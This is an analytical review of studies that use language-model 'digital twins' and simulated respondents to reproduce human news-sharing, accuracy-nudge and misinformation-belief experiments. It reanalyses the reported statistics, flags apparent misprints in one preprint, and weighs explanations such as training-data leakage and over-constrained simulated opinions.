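Peng and colleagues conclude that twins, unlike people, are sensitive to how trustworthy a source is. They find this surprising because earlier work suggested that getting people to think about accuracy makes them less willing to share poor-quality news. Their explanation is that people put entertainment ahead of accuracy when both are at stake, as Lane and Brucks argue in their working paper.

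The average effect of a trustworthy source is almost the same for people (0.19 points) and twins (0.20). Peng and colleagues used a different measure to conclude that people have no preference for trustworthy sources. For each person and twin, they paired each of the two trustworthy sources with each of the two untrustworthy ones and calculated how often the trustworthy source had the higher part-worth. The average was 69% for twins and 46% for people. They inferred that people have no preference because the margin of error for people (41% to 52%) includes 50%.

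The two measures can differ because one reflects the size of a preference and the other only its direction. If half of a group adds 0.4 points for a trustworthy source and the other half adds nothing, the average is 0.2 and the trustworthy source wins half the time. If everyone adds 0.2 points instead, the average is still 0.2, but the trustworthy source wins every time.

People who give every article the same rating may account for much of the gap. All their part-worths are zero, so every comparison is a tie, and Peng and colleagues don't count a tie as preferring the trustworthy source. A group of only such people would score 0%, even though nobody in it prefers Reddit to the BBC. With many ties in the data, a score of 50% no longer indicates indifference.

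If only 33% of people rated everything alike and the rest favoured trustworthy sources as often as twins did, the overall figure would be 67% of 69%, or 46%, as observed. The same assumption roughly fits the results for entertaining headlines, which won 55% of comparisons among people and 80% among twins, a gap that ties for 31% of people would explain. It also fits the wide spread of people's headline ranges. People added an average of 0.19 points for a trustworthy source. If a third of them added nothing, the others must have added about 0.29 points on average, which is more than the twins did.

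The preprint doesn't report how many people gave every item the same rating, but there is reason to expect a good number. When asked at the end whether they would ever consider sharing news like this, 45% of respondents said no, and another 2% said they did not use social media. These percentages pool people and twins (they correspond to whole numbers of respondents only if the total is 600), so the share among people alone could be higher or lower. Pennycook and colleagues excluded participants who would never share political content from the main analysis of their accuracy reminder experiment, but Peng and colleagues kept everyone in.

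Another possibility is that people really are divided, with some strongly favouring trusted sources and a larger number mildly favouring Reddit or Quora. Peng and colleagues have made the individual ratings public, so a researcher could settle this by counting the people whose 18 ratings are identical and repeating the comparison without them. Until then, it is safer to conclude that source had a small effect on both people and their twins, of about the same average size.

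Equal effects do not prove that people and twins care equally about accuracy, either. Respondents rated the trustworthiness of the trustworthy sources at 74% and of the untrustworthy ones at 38%, but these figures also pool people and twins. If twins saw a wider gap in trust than people did, the same 0.2-point effect would mean they gave trust less weight.

### How noise affects the ranges

Each regression estimates 11 numbers from 18 ratings: the baseline, three part-worths each for headline and source, two for likes, and one each for slant and content type. With so little data per person, every part-worth contains a fair amount of error. Across 300 people, the errors mostly cancel out in the average part-worths but not in the ranges. A range is never negative, so random differences between options can only add to an attribute's apparent importance.

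The inflation is greater for features with more options, because the highest and lowest of four noisy numbers tend to be further apart than just two noisy numbers are. Suppose a person has no preferences and their ratings vary at random with a standard deviation of half a point. If the 18 ratings are spread evenly over the options, the expected range is about 0.19 for a feature with two options, 0.35 for one with three and 0.49 for one with four.

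People's actual average ranges were 0.21 for content type (two options), 0.39 for likes (three) and 0.62 for source (four). Noise of half a point could therefore produce nearly all of the range for content type and likes, and most of the range for source. The typical noise can't have been much greater, or the range for content type would have been above 0.21. Noise alone is less likely to explain people's range for slant, which was 0.33 with two options, and it can't explain their range for the headline, which is far too large.

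None of this explains the twins' response to likes. Their average range is 0.99, almost the same as the 0.98-point difference between their average part-worths for 20 and 2,000 likes. This happens when nearly every twin responds in the same direction. For people, the figures are 0.39 and 0.12 respectively. The true gap between people and twins on likes is therefore probably wider, after allowing for noise, than the ranges suggest.

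### Percentages that do not add up

The preprint also reports what percentage of each group preferred one option to another, but several of these percentages fall outside their own confidence intervals. Each percentage should be the midpoint of its interval, which is true for headline and source but often not for the other features.

| Preference | People: printed | People: midpoint | Twins: printed | Twins: midpoint |
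|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 likes over 2,000 | 54% | 46% | 1% | 99% |
| Conservative over liberal | 61% | 39% | 39% | 61% |
| Entertaining over informative content | 59% | 41% | 40% | 40% |

In every row except the twins' figure for content type, the printed percentage and the midpoint of its interval add up to 100%. The intervals most likely describe the opposite preference. If so, 46% of people had a higher part-worth for 2,000 likes than for 20, and the printed 54% is everyone else, including people with no preference. The differences between groups that Peng and colleagues report also match the midpoints. For likes, they report −0.537, which is 46% minus 99% before rounding.

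Some conclusions in the paper's text depend on these figures. Peng and colleagues write that people significantly preferred entertaining to informative content and that twins preferred the reverse. The average part-worths show the opposite for both groups, although the effects are tiny. The "informative" label adds 0.06 points for people and subtracts 0.07 for twins. They also write that people preferred 2,000 likes to 200, which matches the average part-worths, but the printed percentage shows 58% preferring 200.

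The description of the twins' ranges is also inconsistent. In the results section, the headline is significantly more important to twins than likes, but in the discussion, twins relied on the two equally. Where the directions conflict, the average part-worths are the better guide because they don't depend on how ties are counted. A researcher who needs the percentages should recalculate them from the public data.

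### What people and twins say matters

After the rating task, everyone answered direct questions about the five features. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how important each feature is when sharing news on social media and how much it helps in judging whether an article is accurate.

| Feature | Importance: people | Importance: twins | Helps judge accuracy: people | Helps judge accuracy: twins |
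|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 5.46 | 5.33 | 3.63 | 3.04 |
| Source | 5.19 | 5.97 | 5.81 | 6.10 |
| Content type | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.08 | 2.59 |
| Political slant | 3.61 | 3.93 | 3.63 | 2.64 |
| Likes | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.33 | 1.27 |

The twins are fairly similar to people in how important they say each feature is. They rank likes last and political slant second to last, as people do, and their averages for headline and content type do not differ significantly from people's. A researcher who checked the twins only with this question might well conclude that they are suitable for studying news sharing.

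Yet the same twins reacted strongly to likes, which they rated the least important of the five features, at 2.19. They rated an article almost a full point higher when it had 2,000 likes. By their own account, they weren't treating likes as a sign of accuracy, since they gave them 1.27 out of 7 for that purpose. People were more consistent about likes, which they called unimportant and mostly ignored, but they rated content type at 4.73 for importance although the label hardly affected what they would share. A twin's stated priorities don't reliably predict its responses, so researchers need to vary the feature itself.

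In a final question, people and twins rated whether it is more important for shared news to be correct or entertaining, on a scale from 1 ("verifiably correct") to 6 ("entertaining"). People averaged 2.83 and twins 2.12, a significant difference. Both groups leaned towards accuracy, twins more than people. Peng and colleagues write that people were more likely than twins to say accuracy is more important, but this reverses the result, because lower numbers on this scale mean more concern for accuracy.

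The correction weakens Peng and colleagues' claim that people believe they care about accuracy while twins act on it. Twins report more concern for accuracy than people do, but a trustworthy source raises both groups' ratings by a fifth of a point.

The twins' answers to this question also varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.61 against 1.73. Because the twins averaged 2.12 with so little spread, at most about one in ten could have chosen the entertainment half of the scale. People's answers varied enough that a fair number probably fell in that half. The twins therefore largely fail to reproduce the people who openly put entertainment first.

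### Political labels and true stories

The result for political slant is hard to interpret because the stories themselves weren't political. Slant was only a label, so a participant might see the nursing home story marked "conservative" in one profile and "liberal" in another. People may have sensibly ignored the label because its meaning isn't obvious. Twins may be more likely to treat it as information because they receive every feature as text in a prompt.

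Peng and colleagues conclude that twins represent their humans as more liberal than they are. Toubia and colleagues' earlier finding that twins were more favourable to vaccination and immigration than the people they copy gives this some support. But although twins preferred the liberal label by 0.29 points on average, some favoured the conservative one. For a feature with two options, the range is the size of the preference in either direction, and among twins it averages 0.70. If 61% of twins favoured the liberal label, as the interval suggests, then on average they did so by about 0.8 points, and the remaining twins favoured the conservative label by about 0.5.

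Twins could produce the same pattern just by matching the label to their human's party, which is in the prompt. If the 300 people included more liberals than conservatives, the average would tilt towards the liberal label even if every twin had its human's politics right. The twins' error would then be reacting too strongly to a label that people barely notice. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to measure partisan congruence, the match between an article's slant and the politics of the person who sees it, by comparing liberals and conservatives separately. Peng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

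A more basic limit is that the study contained no misinformation. All four headlines were inspired by real ones from trustworthy news organisations, so a person who shared the gold toilet story from Reddit was not spreading a falsehood. The study used the source as a proxy for accuracy, which is reasonable but incomplete. Both groups rated the source the most useful feature for judging whether an article is accurate, but people also consider whether a story sounds plausible, and the sword fight sounds invented whoever reports it. Without false headlines, the study could not measure sharing discernment in either group. The pretest also selected only entertaining stories. Including dull ones would probably show a larger effect of entertainment on people, and might change the comparison with twins.

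## Do accuracy reminders change twins as they change people?

Another of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, "Accuracy Nudges for Misinformation", tested whether accuracy reminders affect twins as they affect people. Unlike the experiment on news features, it included false headlines. The reminders made twins much more discerning but had no measurable effect on people's discernment.

### The experiment

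The design comes from Pennycook and colleagues' Study 5, in which reminders improved discernment for political headlines. Peng and colleagues used entertaining, non-political headlines because a story's entertainment value might compete with accuracy for people's attention.

The study had 1,003 human participants, with an average age of 49, and a digital twin of each. All rated how likely they would be to share 16 headlines, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). Eight headlines were false, such as "Rare Pink Bananas Discovered, Touted as Nature's Cotton Candy", attributed to The Funny Times. The other eight drew on real stories, such as "Spotify Launches Playlists For Dogs Left Home Alone", attributed to BBC News. The true headlines included all four from the experiment on news features, among them the ones about the gold toilet and the sword fight.

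The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions and put the twin in the same one:

- No task: participants went straight to the 16 headlines.
- Funniness rating: participants first rated how funny or entertaining a separate headline was, supposedly to help with future studies. This is a second control, as in the original study.
- Accuracy rating: participants got the same cover story but rated accuracy instead.
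- Importance question: participants said whether they agreed that it is important to share only accurate and unbiased content on social media.

The two preliminary rating tasks used headlines from the original study, without their pictures. Peng and colleagues write that participants saw two headlines in random order, but also that each participant saw one of four. If participants saw two, the accuracy task may have been a stronger reminder than the original, which used a single headline.

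### The average ratings

Peng and colleagues plot the average ratings in a chart and print the regression coefficients behind them. Adding up the coefficients recovers the averages. The starting point is people's average for false headlines with no task, which is 2.82. To get the twins' average for true headlines after the accuracy rating, one adds the adjustments for being a twin (+0.32), for a true headline (−0.03) and for the accuracy rating (−0.04), and then the four adjustments for combinations of these:

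2.82 + 0.32 − 0.03 − 0.04 + 0.01 − 0.31 + 0.05 + 0.57 = 3.39

The same method gives all 16 averages, which may be off by a few hundredths because of rounding.

| Condition | People: false | People: true | Twins: false | Twins: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 2.82 | 2.79 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Funniness rating | 2.95 | 2.78 | 3.35 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy rating | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 3.39 |
| Importance question | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 3.04 |

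With no task, neither people nor twins are more willing to share true headlines than false ones, and twins are about 0.3 points more willing than people to share either kind. The accuracy-rating task hardly changes people's average willingness to share, but it lowers the twins' average by 0.35 points for false headlines and raises it by 0.27 for true ones.

The next table shows how much each task changed discernment compared with no task, with 95% confidence intervals.

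| Task | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating | +0.05 (−0.16 to 0.25) | +0.61 (0.41 to 0.82) |
| Importance question | +0.03 (−0.17 to 0.23) | +0.44 (0.24 to 0.64) |
| Funniness rating | −0.14 (−0.34 to 0.07) | +0.06 (−0.14 to 0.26) |

Both reminders significantly affected twins (p < 0.001), but neither significantly affected people. The difference in effect between the groups was also significant for both reminders, and it remained so in two other versions of the regression. Peng and colleagues also repeated the original study's analysis, which counts the percentage of ratings in the upper half of the scale and excludes anyone who would never share such content. By that measure, the accuracy rating raised discernment by 14 percentage points in twins and 1 point in people.

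The result for people is weaker evidence against reminders than it looks. The interval for people after the accuracy rating includes 0.19 points, the average gain in the 20 experiments that Pennycook and Rand combined. Roozenbeek and colleagues also found only a very small effect. The reminders may therefore have had their usual, very small effect on people.

The twins exaggerated the published finding on new material, and this conclusion holds whether people's true gain was zero or 0.19. The lowest plausible gain for twins after the accuracy rating, 0.41 points, is more than twice the usual human gain and well above the gain of about 0.27 points in the original political study.

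### When people share less of everything

The importance question lowered people's willingness to share by about 0.3 points for false and true headlines alike, so their discernment hardly changed.

In the preregistered regression, the coefficient for the importance question is printed as +0.32, which would mean that the question made people more willing to share false headlines. The sign is almost certainly a misprint, because two further regressions on the same data give −0.32 and the analysis of upper-half ratings also shows a decrease. The averages above use the negative sign. The twins' result in the analysis of upper-half ratings contains a similar error. The importance question has a coefficient of +0.10 but a t-statistic of −4.07, and the two should have the same sign.

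Peng and colleagues are correct that reminders did not reliably improve discernment, that is, reduce people's willingness to share false headlines "versus true" ones. But willingness to share false headlines did fall by 11% after the importance question, from 2.82 to 2.50, close to the 10% reduction that Pennycook and Rand found on average. Sharing of true headlines fell just as much, whereas it held steady in the earlier experiments.

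This might be enough for someone who only wants fewer falsehoods in circulation. But if most of what people see is true, a question that reduces all sharing equally will mostly reduce the sharing of true stories.

One possible explanation is that the question made people more cautious without helping them see which headlines were false. Someone who doesn't know whether pink bananas exist, for example, can respond to a reminder only by sharing less in general. Peng and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the accuracy of the 16 headlines, so we can't tell from the data whether people knew which ones were false.

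The twins responded quite differently to the same question. Their willingness to share fell by 0.52 points for false headlines but by only 0.08 for true ones.

### Refusals and middling answers

People's and twins' ratings were also distributed differently, which the averages don't show. Many people gave the lowest rating, which amounts to refusing to share. Twins' ratings clustered around the middle, and more of them fell in the "likely" half. For example, ten people could average 2.8 with four ratings of 1 and six of 4, while ten twins could average 3.1 with nine ratings of 3 and one of 4. Peng and colleagues describe people as defaulting to inaction and twins as generally more inclined to share.

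One of the further regressions makes it possible to measure this under-dispersion. It estimates each person's general willingness to share, which has a variance of 1.01, and the gap between each twin and its human, which has a variance of 1.05. The correlation between the two is −0.82. The variance of the twins' own willingness is therefore:

1.01 + 1.05 − 2 × 0.82 × √(1.01 × 1.05) ≈ 0.37

That is a standard deviation of about 1.0 points for people and 0.6 for twins. The strong negative correlation means that twins tend to be too willing to share when their humans are reluctant, and not willing enough when their humans are keen.

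The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.27 between a person's general willingness to share and their twin's. This is somewhat higher than the average correlation of 0.197 across all 164 outcomes, although the regression removes some of the noise that lowers ordinary correlations. Twins therefore give a little information about who is more willing to share, even though they get the overall level and spread wrong.

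Twins gave the individual headlines higher ratings than people did, but were less likely to say they would ever share such news. At the end of the survey, participants said whether they would ever consider sharing news like the headlines they had seen. Judging by the number of ratings in the analysis that excludes those who would not, 604 of the 1,003 people said they would, but only 451 of the twins did. A researcher who asked only this general question would have thought that twins were more reluctant to share than people. Twins were similarly inconsistent about likes, which they rated unimportant but responded to strongly.

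Refusals to share can explain only a small part of the gap between people and twins in their response to reminders. Someone who already answers 1 to every headline can't go any lower, so a large group of refusers could hide a real improvement among everyone else. But the analysis of upper-half ratings leaves out people who would never share such news, and the remaining 604 still improved by only about 1 percentage point, with an interval from −5 to 6.

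### What a study of twins alone would have found

A researcher who ran this experiment only on twins would have concluded that accuracy reminders work well on entertaining news. The researcher might have recommended the accuracy rating in particular, because it reduced twins' sharing of false stories and increased their sharing of true ones. In people, the rating had no measurable effect on either. The importance question would also have looked useful, because it reduced twins' sharing of false stories and barely reduced their sharing of true ones. In people, it reduced sharing of true stories as much as sharing of false ones.

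A larger sample of twins would have narrowed the interval around 0.61 but would not have moved the estimate closer to the result for people.

The twins did get one comparison right. In both groups, the importance question reduced the sharing of false headlines more than the accuracy rating did (0.32 points versus 0.04 in people, and 0.52 versus 0.35 in twins). But researchers could not have known to trust this finding without the human data.

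Partial checks against human data can also mislead. After the accuracy rating, the average for false headlines is 2.78 among people and 2.79 among twins. A researcher who compared only those averages would find almost perfect agreement, but it comes from two errors that cancel out. The twins start about 0.3 points too high, and the reminder then lowers their ratings by about that amount when it should hardly change them. To validate twins for this kind of experiment, a researcher has to compare how much twins and people change between conditions, separately for true and false headlines.

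### Why did the twins respond so strongly?

Peng and colleagues suggest that twins, unlike people, do not feel the pleasure of entertaining content. The fun of sharing a strange story may outweigh people's concern for accuracy, especially if they share to play or bond with others. Without that pleasure, twins may follow the priorities in their training and act as "idealized rational agents".

This explanation doesn't fit well with the results for twins who received no reminder. If nothing competes with accuracy, those twins should already have preferred true headlines, but their discernment was −0.02. Twins also respond to entertainment, which a model can do without feeling amused. In the experiment on news features, they gave more entertaining headlines a bonus of 0.60 points, close to people's 0.74. After rating how funny a headline was, they also became 0.2 to 0.3 points more willing to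 share both true and false stories.

The main alternative explanation is that the model learned the published finding from its training text. The original reminder experiment appeared in *Nature* in 2021, and its main result is simple: people share indiscriminately until something makes them think about accuracy. The twins behaved the same way. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the model to account for human "cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases", of which inattention to accuracy is a well-known example. Peng and colleagues cite this experiment as one where twins followed the literature when its prediction was clear.

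Another of their studies fits the same pattern. It tested default effects, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. With the exact wording of a famous organ donation experiment, twins showed a strong default effect and people showed none. When the question was modified to be about green energy, people showed the effect, but there was no significant effect among twins.

Other evidence for leakage is mixed. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a conformity effect in the language model Llama 70B fell from 46% to 4% when new surface content replaced the experiment's familiar material. But in the reminder experiment, the effect was large even though twins rated 16 headlines that were different from the original ones. This counts against the simplest kind of leakage, which depends on recognising particular headlines, though a broader kind is still possible because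 the reminders closely followed the original study.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested whether models that can identify a study are also better at simulating its participants. The two abilities did not always go together. One model reproduced people's behaviour in a study it did not recognise, while two models recognised a study but failed to reproduce its participants' behaviour. So even if the twins' base model can identify the reminder experiment, this would not prove that leakage caused the result.

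The size and composition of the twins' effect are also hard to explain by leakage. Their gain in discernment after the accuracy rating was more than double the original one. The published effect comes mainly from less sharing of false headlines, but over two-fifths of the twins' gain came from more sharing of true ones. If leakage is responsible, the model seems to have picked up the direction of the finding but not its details.

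A third possibility is that twins stick too closely to the answers they have just given. A language model generates its answers in order, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. The prompt also included an instruction to "remain consistent" with the person's previous answers. A twin that has just agreed that only accurate content deserves sharing may then rate the headlines to match, while a person may agree and give it no further thought. Consistency could also explain why twins' willingness to share rose after they rated how funny a headline was.

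Participants in the other three conditions answered the importance question after rating the headlines, and every twin had the whole questionnaire in its prompt from the start. The twins in the no-task condition therefore also had a question about the importance of accuracy in their prompts, but it had no visible effect on their discernment. The main difference from the importance condition was that the question came after the headlines instead of before them. This fits twins keeping their ratings consistent with earlier answers, but it also fits leakage, since the published experiments put the reminder first as well.

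General suggestibility is a less likely explanation. When Peng and colleagues asked participants to write an argument against their own view of universal basic income, people's attitudes moved towards the other side by 6.2 points on a 100-point scale and twins' by only 2.8. Twins also reacted less than people to imagined scenarios, such as a teammate missing a deadline. If twins gave whatever answers a survey seemed designed to produce, they should have changed more than people in those tasks too.

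On balance, leakage and consistency both fit the results better than a lack of pleasure does, but the experiment can't distinguish between those two. A researcher could test consistency with a preliminary task that has no published studies on it, such as rating whether a headline is well written. If twins then became much more willing to share well-written headlines and people did not, consistency would be the better explanation. Running the reminders on empty personas would show whether the effect depends on the personal data.

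### Were the twins responding to truth?

All eight true headlines were attributed to generally trusted sources, such as The Economist and PBS News, and all eight false ones to distrusted sources, such as Reddit and The National Enquirer. People and twins together rated the first group of sources 72% trustworthy and the second 28%. When the reminder made twins favour the true headlines, they may have been responding only to the source names. A study that attributed some false stories to the BBC and some true ones to Quora could test this.

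The true and false headlines also differ in subject. Most of the false ones are about discoveries in nature or science, such as singing spiders and rat-sized elephants, while most of the true ones are about people in absurd situations, such as a woman whose assigned seat on a plane was in the bathroom. An accuracy reminder might therefore make twins wary of surprising claims about nature or science, whether or not they are true. One of the false headlines, about the Bermuda Triangle, is also almost too vague to be false, because it claims only that a new theory offers a surprising explanation.

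The base model may also have had information that people lacked. The true headlines drew on real news reports, some of which were probably in its training text, and this could partly explain how twins told true headlines from false ones. Only 0.4% of participants said they had looked up any of the headlines, and most people would not remember an old story about a stolen toilet. Peng and colleagues found in other studies that twins tend to show more knowledge than the people they represent, and an accuracy reminder may simply prompt the model to use that knowledge. Using newly invented false stories and true stories published after the model's training would keep twins from relying on stories in the training text.

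With only eight headlines of each kind, even the result without a reminder is uncertain. When the regression allows for differences between individual headlines, people's discernment with no task could plausibly be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.43. In the experiment on news features, a trustworthy source added about 0.2 points to both groups' ratings, so the true headlines here should have had a small advantage from their sources alone. That advantage did not appear, which suggests that the false headlines may have been slightly more appealing in other ways, and that the average near zero may not mean people are indifferent to truth.

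The missing pictures mainly complicate comparisons with the original study. People and twins both worked from text in the sharing task, so the lack of pictures can't easily explain why their responses differed. It might help explain why people responded less than the original participants had, but so might the change from political to entertaining news, the different sample or the years between the two experiments.

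The most important gap is that Peng and colleagues did not test the twins on the original political headlines. If the twins also gained about 0.6 points there, they would be exaggerating the effect of reminders on any kind of news. If they gained much less, something about entertaining stories would be making them overreact. Anyone could run this test on the public twins and compare the average gain with the published one. But a researcher would have to show people both kinds of headline in the same experiment to find out whether the type of news changes how they respond.

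## Do simulated respondents separate believing a claim from wanting to share it?

Peng and colleagues asked twins which headlines they would share but not which they believed, so their experiments can't show whether a twin would share a story it rates as false, as people sometimes do. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) asked both questions of simulated respondents modelled on real survey participants. Belief and sharing were almost perfectly linked in most of the simulated data, but much more loosely among the real participants.

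### Three surveys and their simulated copies

The human answers come from three online surveys. Every claim in them was false or misleading, so the data can't measure discernment.

| Survey | People | Claims | Belief question | Sharing question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public health, 2023 | 486 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 |
| US climate change, 2025 | 377 | 3 | Agree or disagree | Likely or unlikely |
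| South Korean pandemic politics, 2020 | 708 | 5 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

Each person's profile had three parts: demographics; attitudes and media habits, such as political leaning, trust in science and use of social media; and a description of the person's network. For the network description, participants had named people they talk to, answered questions about them and indicated how well these contacts knew one another. These profiles contain more than a demographics-only persona but far less than the 500 answers behind a Twin-2K-500 twin.

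The model received a participant's profile and a health claim, such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals." It was instructed to answer as that participant, and it rated the claim from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate). A separate prompt with the same profile and claim asked how much the participant agreed with the statement "I am willing to share this information with my friends or family."

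The questions about belief and sharing were in separate prompts, so the sharing prompt did not include the model's belief rating. Any link between the two answers must therefore come from the profile, the claim and the model itself, not from consistency with an earlier answer. Such consistency is one possible explanation for the twins' strong response to accuracy reminders.

Choi and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini), DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4.1-fast and two versions of OLMo 3.1, whose training text is public. They ran some of these both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 13 set-ups. They also varied the prompt. The original put the network first, a second version put it last, and a third replaced the detailed answers with summary scores.

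### How closely belief and sharing go together

The table shows the rank correlation between belief and willingness to share. The correlation is 1 if both rank respondents in the same order.

| | Public health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Simulated, original prompt | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |
| Simulated, network last | 0.930 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
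| Simulated, summary scores | 0.898 | 0.953 | 0.742 |

People were sometimes more willing to share a claim than to believe it, and sometimes less. On average, they rated the Bluetooth claim 1.33 for accuracy but 1.57 for sharing, so at least some were more willing to share it than to call it accurate. In the climate survey, people agreed with half the claims but were likely to share fewer than a quarter of them.

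The simulated correlations are probably too high to represent any single model, however. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all 13 set-ups for each respondent before calculating them, and averaging removes random variation that would otherwise weaken the link. Suppose that within each set-up 60% of the variation in belief and in sharing comes from a common source, and the remaining 40% is independent noise. The correlation within a set-up is then 0.6. Averaging 13 set-ups divides the noise by 13, and the correlation becomes:

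0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/13) ≈ 0.95

The people's ratings were not smoothed this way. Models trained on similar text are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so averaging probably doesn't account for the whole gap. But a researcher who uses one model should not expect a correlation of exactly 0.95.

### What a near-perfect link removes

When belief and sharing are this closely correlated, almost nobody shares a story without believing it. Suppose 30 people in 100 believe a false story and 30 would share it. The next table shows two populations with these averages. Belief and sharing correlate at 0.95 in one, about as in the simulated climate data, and at 0.43 in the other, about as among the human respondents.

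| | Tight link (0.95) | Loose link (0.43) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe it and would share it | 29 | 18 |
| Believe it but would not share it | 1 | 12 |
| Would share it without believing it | 1 | 12 |
| Neither | 69 | 58 |

Suppose a fact-check convinces every believer that the story is false, and those who believed it stop sharing. In the first population, the number of sharers falls from 30 to 1. In the second, 12 people keep sharing because they never believed the story. They may find it funny or like what it implies about the other party. If the 18 believers were also sharing it for fun, the fact-check would stop no one.

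The two populations would look identical to a researcher who checked only the averages. But tests on the first would make fact-checks look like an almost complete remedy, and simulations of how falsehoods spread would contain the same error. The first population would also be little help in studying entertainment, outrage or loyalty as motives for sharing, because those motives matter most among the 12 people it lacks.

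### Answers that follow the profile too closely

Choi and colleagues also measured how well the profile predicts each answer. They used elastic net regression, which shrinks the weights of weak or overlapping predictors, and tested it on respondents left out of the fitting. The figures are the proportion of variation in each answer that the profile explains.

| Outcome | People | Simulated, original prompt | Simulated, network last | Simulated, summary scores |
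|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: belief | 0.069 | 0.831 | 0.810 | 0.687 |
| Health: sharing | 0.191 | 0.862 | 0.874 | 0.808 |
| Climate: belief | 0.102 | 0.759 | 0.741 | 0.722 |
| Climate: sharing | 0.205 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.734 |
| Politics: belief | 0.228 | 0.740 | 0.751 | 0.736 |
| Politics: sharing | 0.042 | 0.580 | 0.592 | 0.703 |

With the original prompt, the profile explains between 3 and 14 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in people's. Some of this gap is unavoidable because a model's only information about a respondent is the profile, while a person's answer also depends on experiences and tastes that no survey recorded. Even a model that gave the correct average answer for every profile would leave out the differences between people with the same profile, so the profile would explain all the variation in its answers.

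Those differences probably include much of the variation in whether people share claims they don't believe. Two women of the same age, party and trust in science may both know that vaccines don't emit Bluetooth signals, but only one may enjoy sending her sister the claim that they do. A model that answers for the typical woman with that profile can't represent both.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found direct evidence of this tendency. They built simulated respondents from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey and compared answers to 15 attitude questions. The simulated answers correlated with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile at 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, while the real participants' answers correlated with that average at 0.44. The simulated answers correlated less with those of the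 person they represented, at 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

When Suchecki and Florès analysed the two models separately, the profile still explained about 70% of the variation in each model's answers, compared with 19% in people's. So the high explained variance that Choi and colleagues report is not just a result of averaging across models.

### Attitudes over networks

Simulated answers depend much more on a profile's attitudes and media habits than on its personal network. Choi and colleagues removed one part of the profile at a time from the regressions and measured how much predictive power remained. Among people, removing either of these parts caused a substantial loss. In the simulated data, removing the network made little or no difference.

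However, these losses are percentages of very different totals, so the same contribution from the network can produce very different losses. If the network explained 2 percentage points of the variation in health beliefs in both groups, removing it would reduce predictive power by 29% for people (0.02 of 0.069) but only 2% for the simulated respondents (0.02 of 0.831).

Another of their analyses avoids this problem by pooling the human and simulated answers and comparing each feature's effect between the two. The differences were largest for attitudes and habits such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use, and generally smaller for network features. The evidence that models exaggerate the effects of attitudes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignore networks. Either way, a researcher relying on simulated answers would underestimate how much friends influence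 the spread of false claims.

Choi and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty using network information because it is spread over several people and the ties between them. A stated distrust of science bears directly on a vaccine claim, but the ages and politics of several contacts are informative only when combined. The summary-score prompts already combined much of this information, for example by stating the contacts' average political leaning. Choi and colleagues report that such changes to the prompt did not substantially alter the pattern, so difficulty combining information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

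They also examined about 42,600 passages of reasoning that the models wrote with their answers. Three language models identified the features that supported each conclusion, and a feature counted only if all three chose it. Political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and network features relatively rarely. This fits the regressions, although the reasoning a model writes does not necessarily show what determined its answer.

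Finally, Choi and colleagues searched OLMo's public training text for passages that connect misinformation with each feature. They found fewer than 200, in which trust in science, social media use and health literacy often appeared. The search probably undercounted passages about networks, because it matched only exact terms, and many of the network terms were jargon such as "alters' educational attainment" ("alters" are a person's contacts). An ordinary article about people who pick up rumours from friends would not have matched. They treat both analyses as exploratory and do not claim that the training text caused the distortion.

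When a survey has no network data, a researcher might ask a model to supply the missing contacts. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Five older and mostly small models chose friends for 100 simulated Americans from among the other 99. A third of the 1,000 networks looked realistic on five structural measures, such as the average number of ties. But three of the models gave people more contacts from their own party and fewer from the other than real survey participants had reported. The other two mainly gave people too few Republican contacts. A realistic overall structure therefore doesn't show that a model has given each person a realistic partisan mix of friends.

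### Opinions that hang together too tightly

The exaggerated link between belief and sharing fits a pattern found in simulated political attitudes. Political scientists use the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint partly by the proportion of all variation that falls along a single dimension. The simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than people did, and demographic traits accounted for much more of it. Their answers also lacked the weaker patterns that help organise people's opinions.

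A person might favour higher taxes and oppose abortion, for example, or distrust both scientists and big business. Such combinations become rarer when one dimension dominates. Suchecki and Florès estimate that people's answers to the study's 15 questions vary along nearly ten effective dimensions, while the models' answers vary along about five.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured how strongly opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were correlated. Across three models and three US surveys, the correlations were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong among simulated respondents as among people. The newest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had the highest figure, though unlike the other two, it answered all the questions at once.

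Bang and colleagues found that making the answers more random weakens the correlations but also makes simulated respondents less consistent. With one model, Qwen, remedies of this kind left the consistency of repeated answers at 33% to 59% of the level people showed when retested after ten days. A researcher could weaken the link between belief and sharing in the same way, but this would produce respondents who share a false story in one run and refuse in the next, rather than people who reliably share stories for fun.

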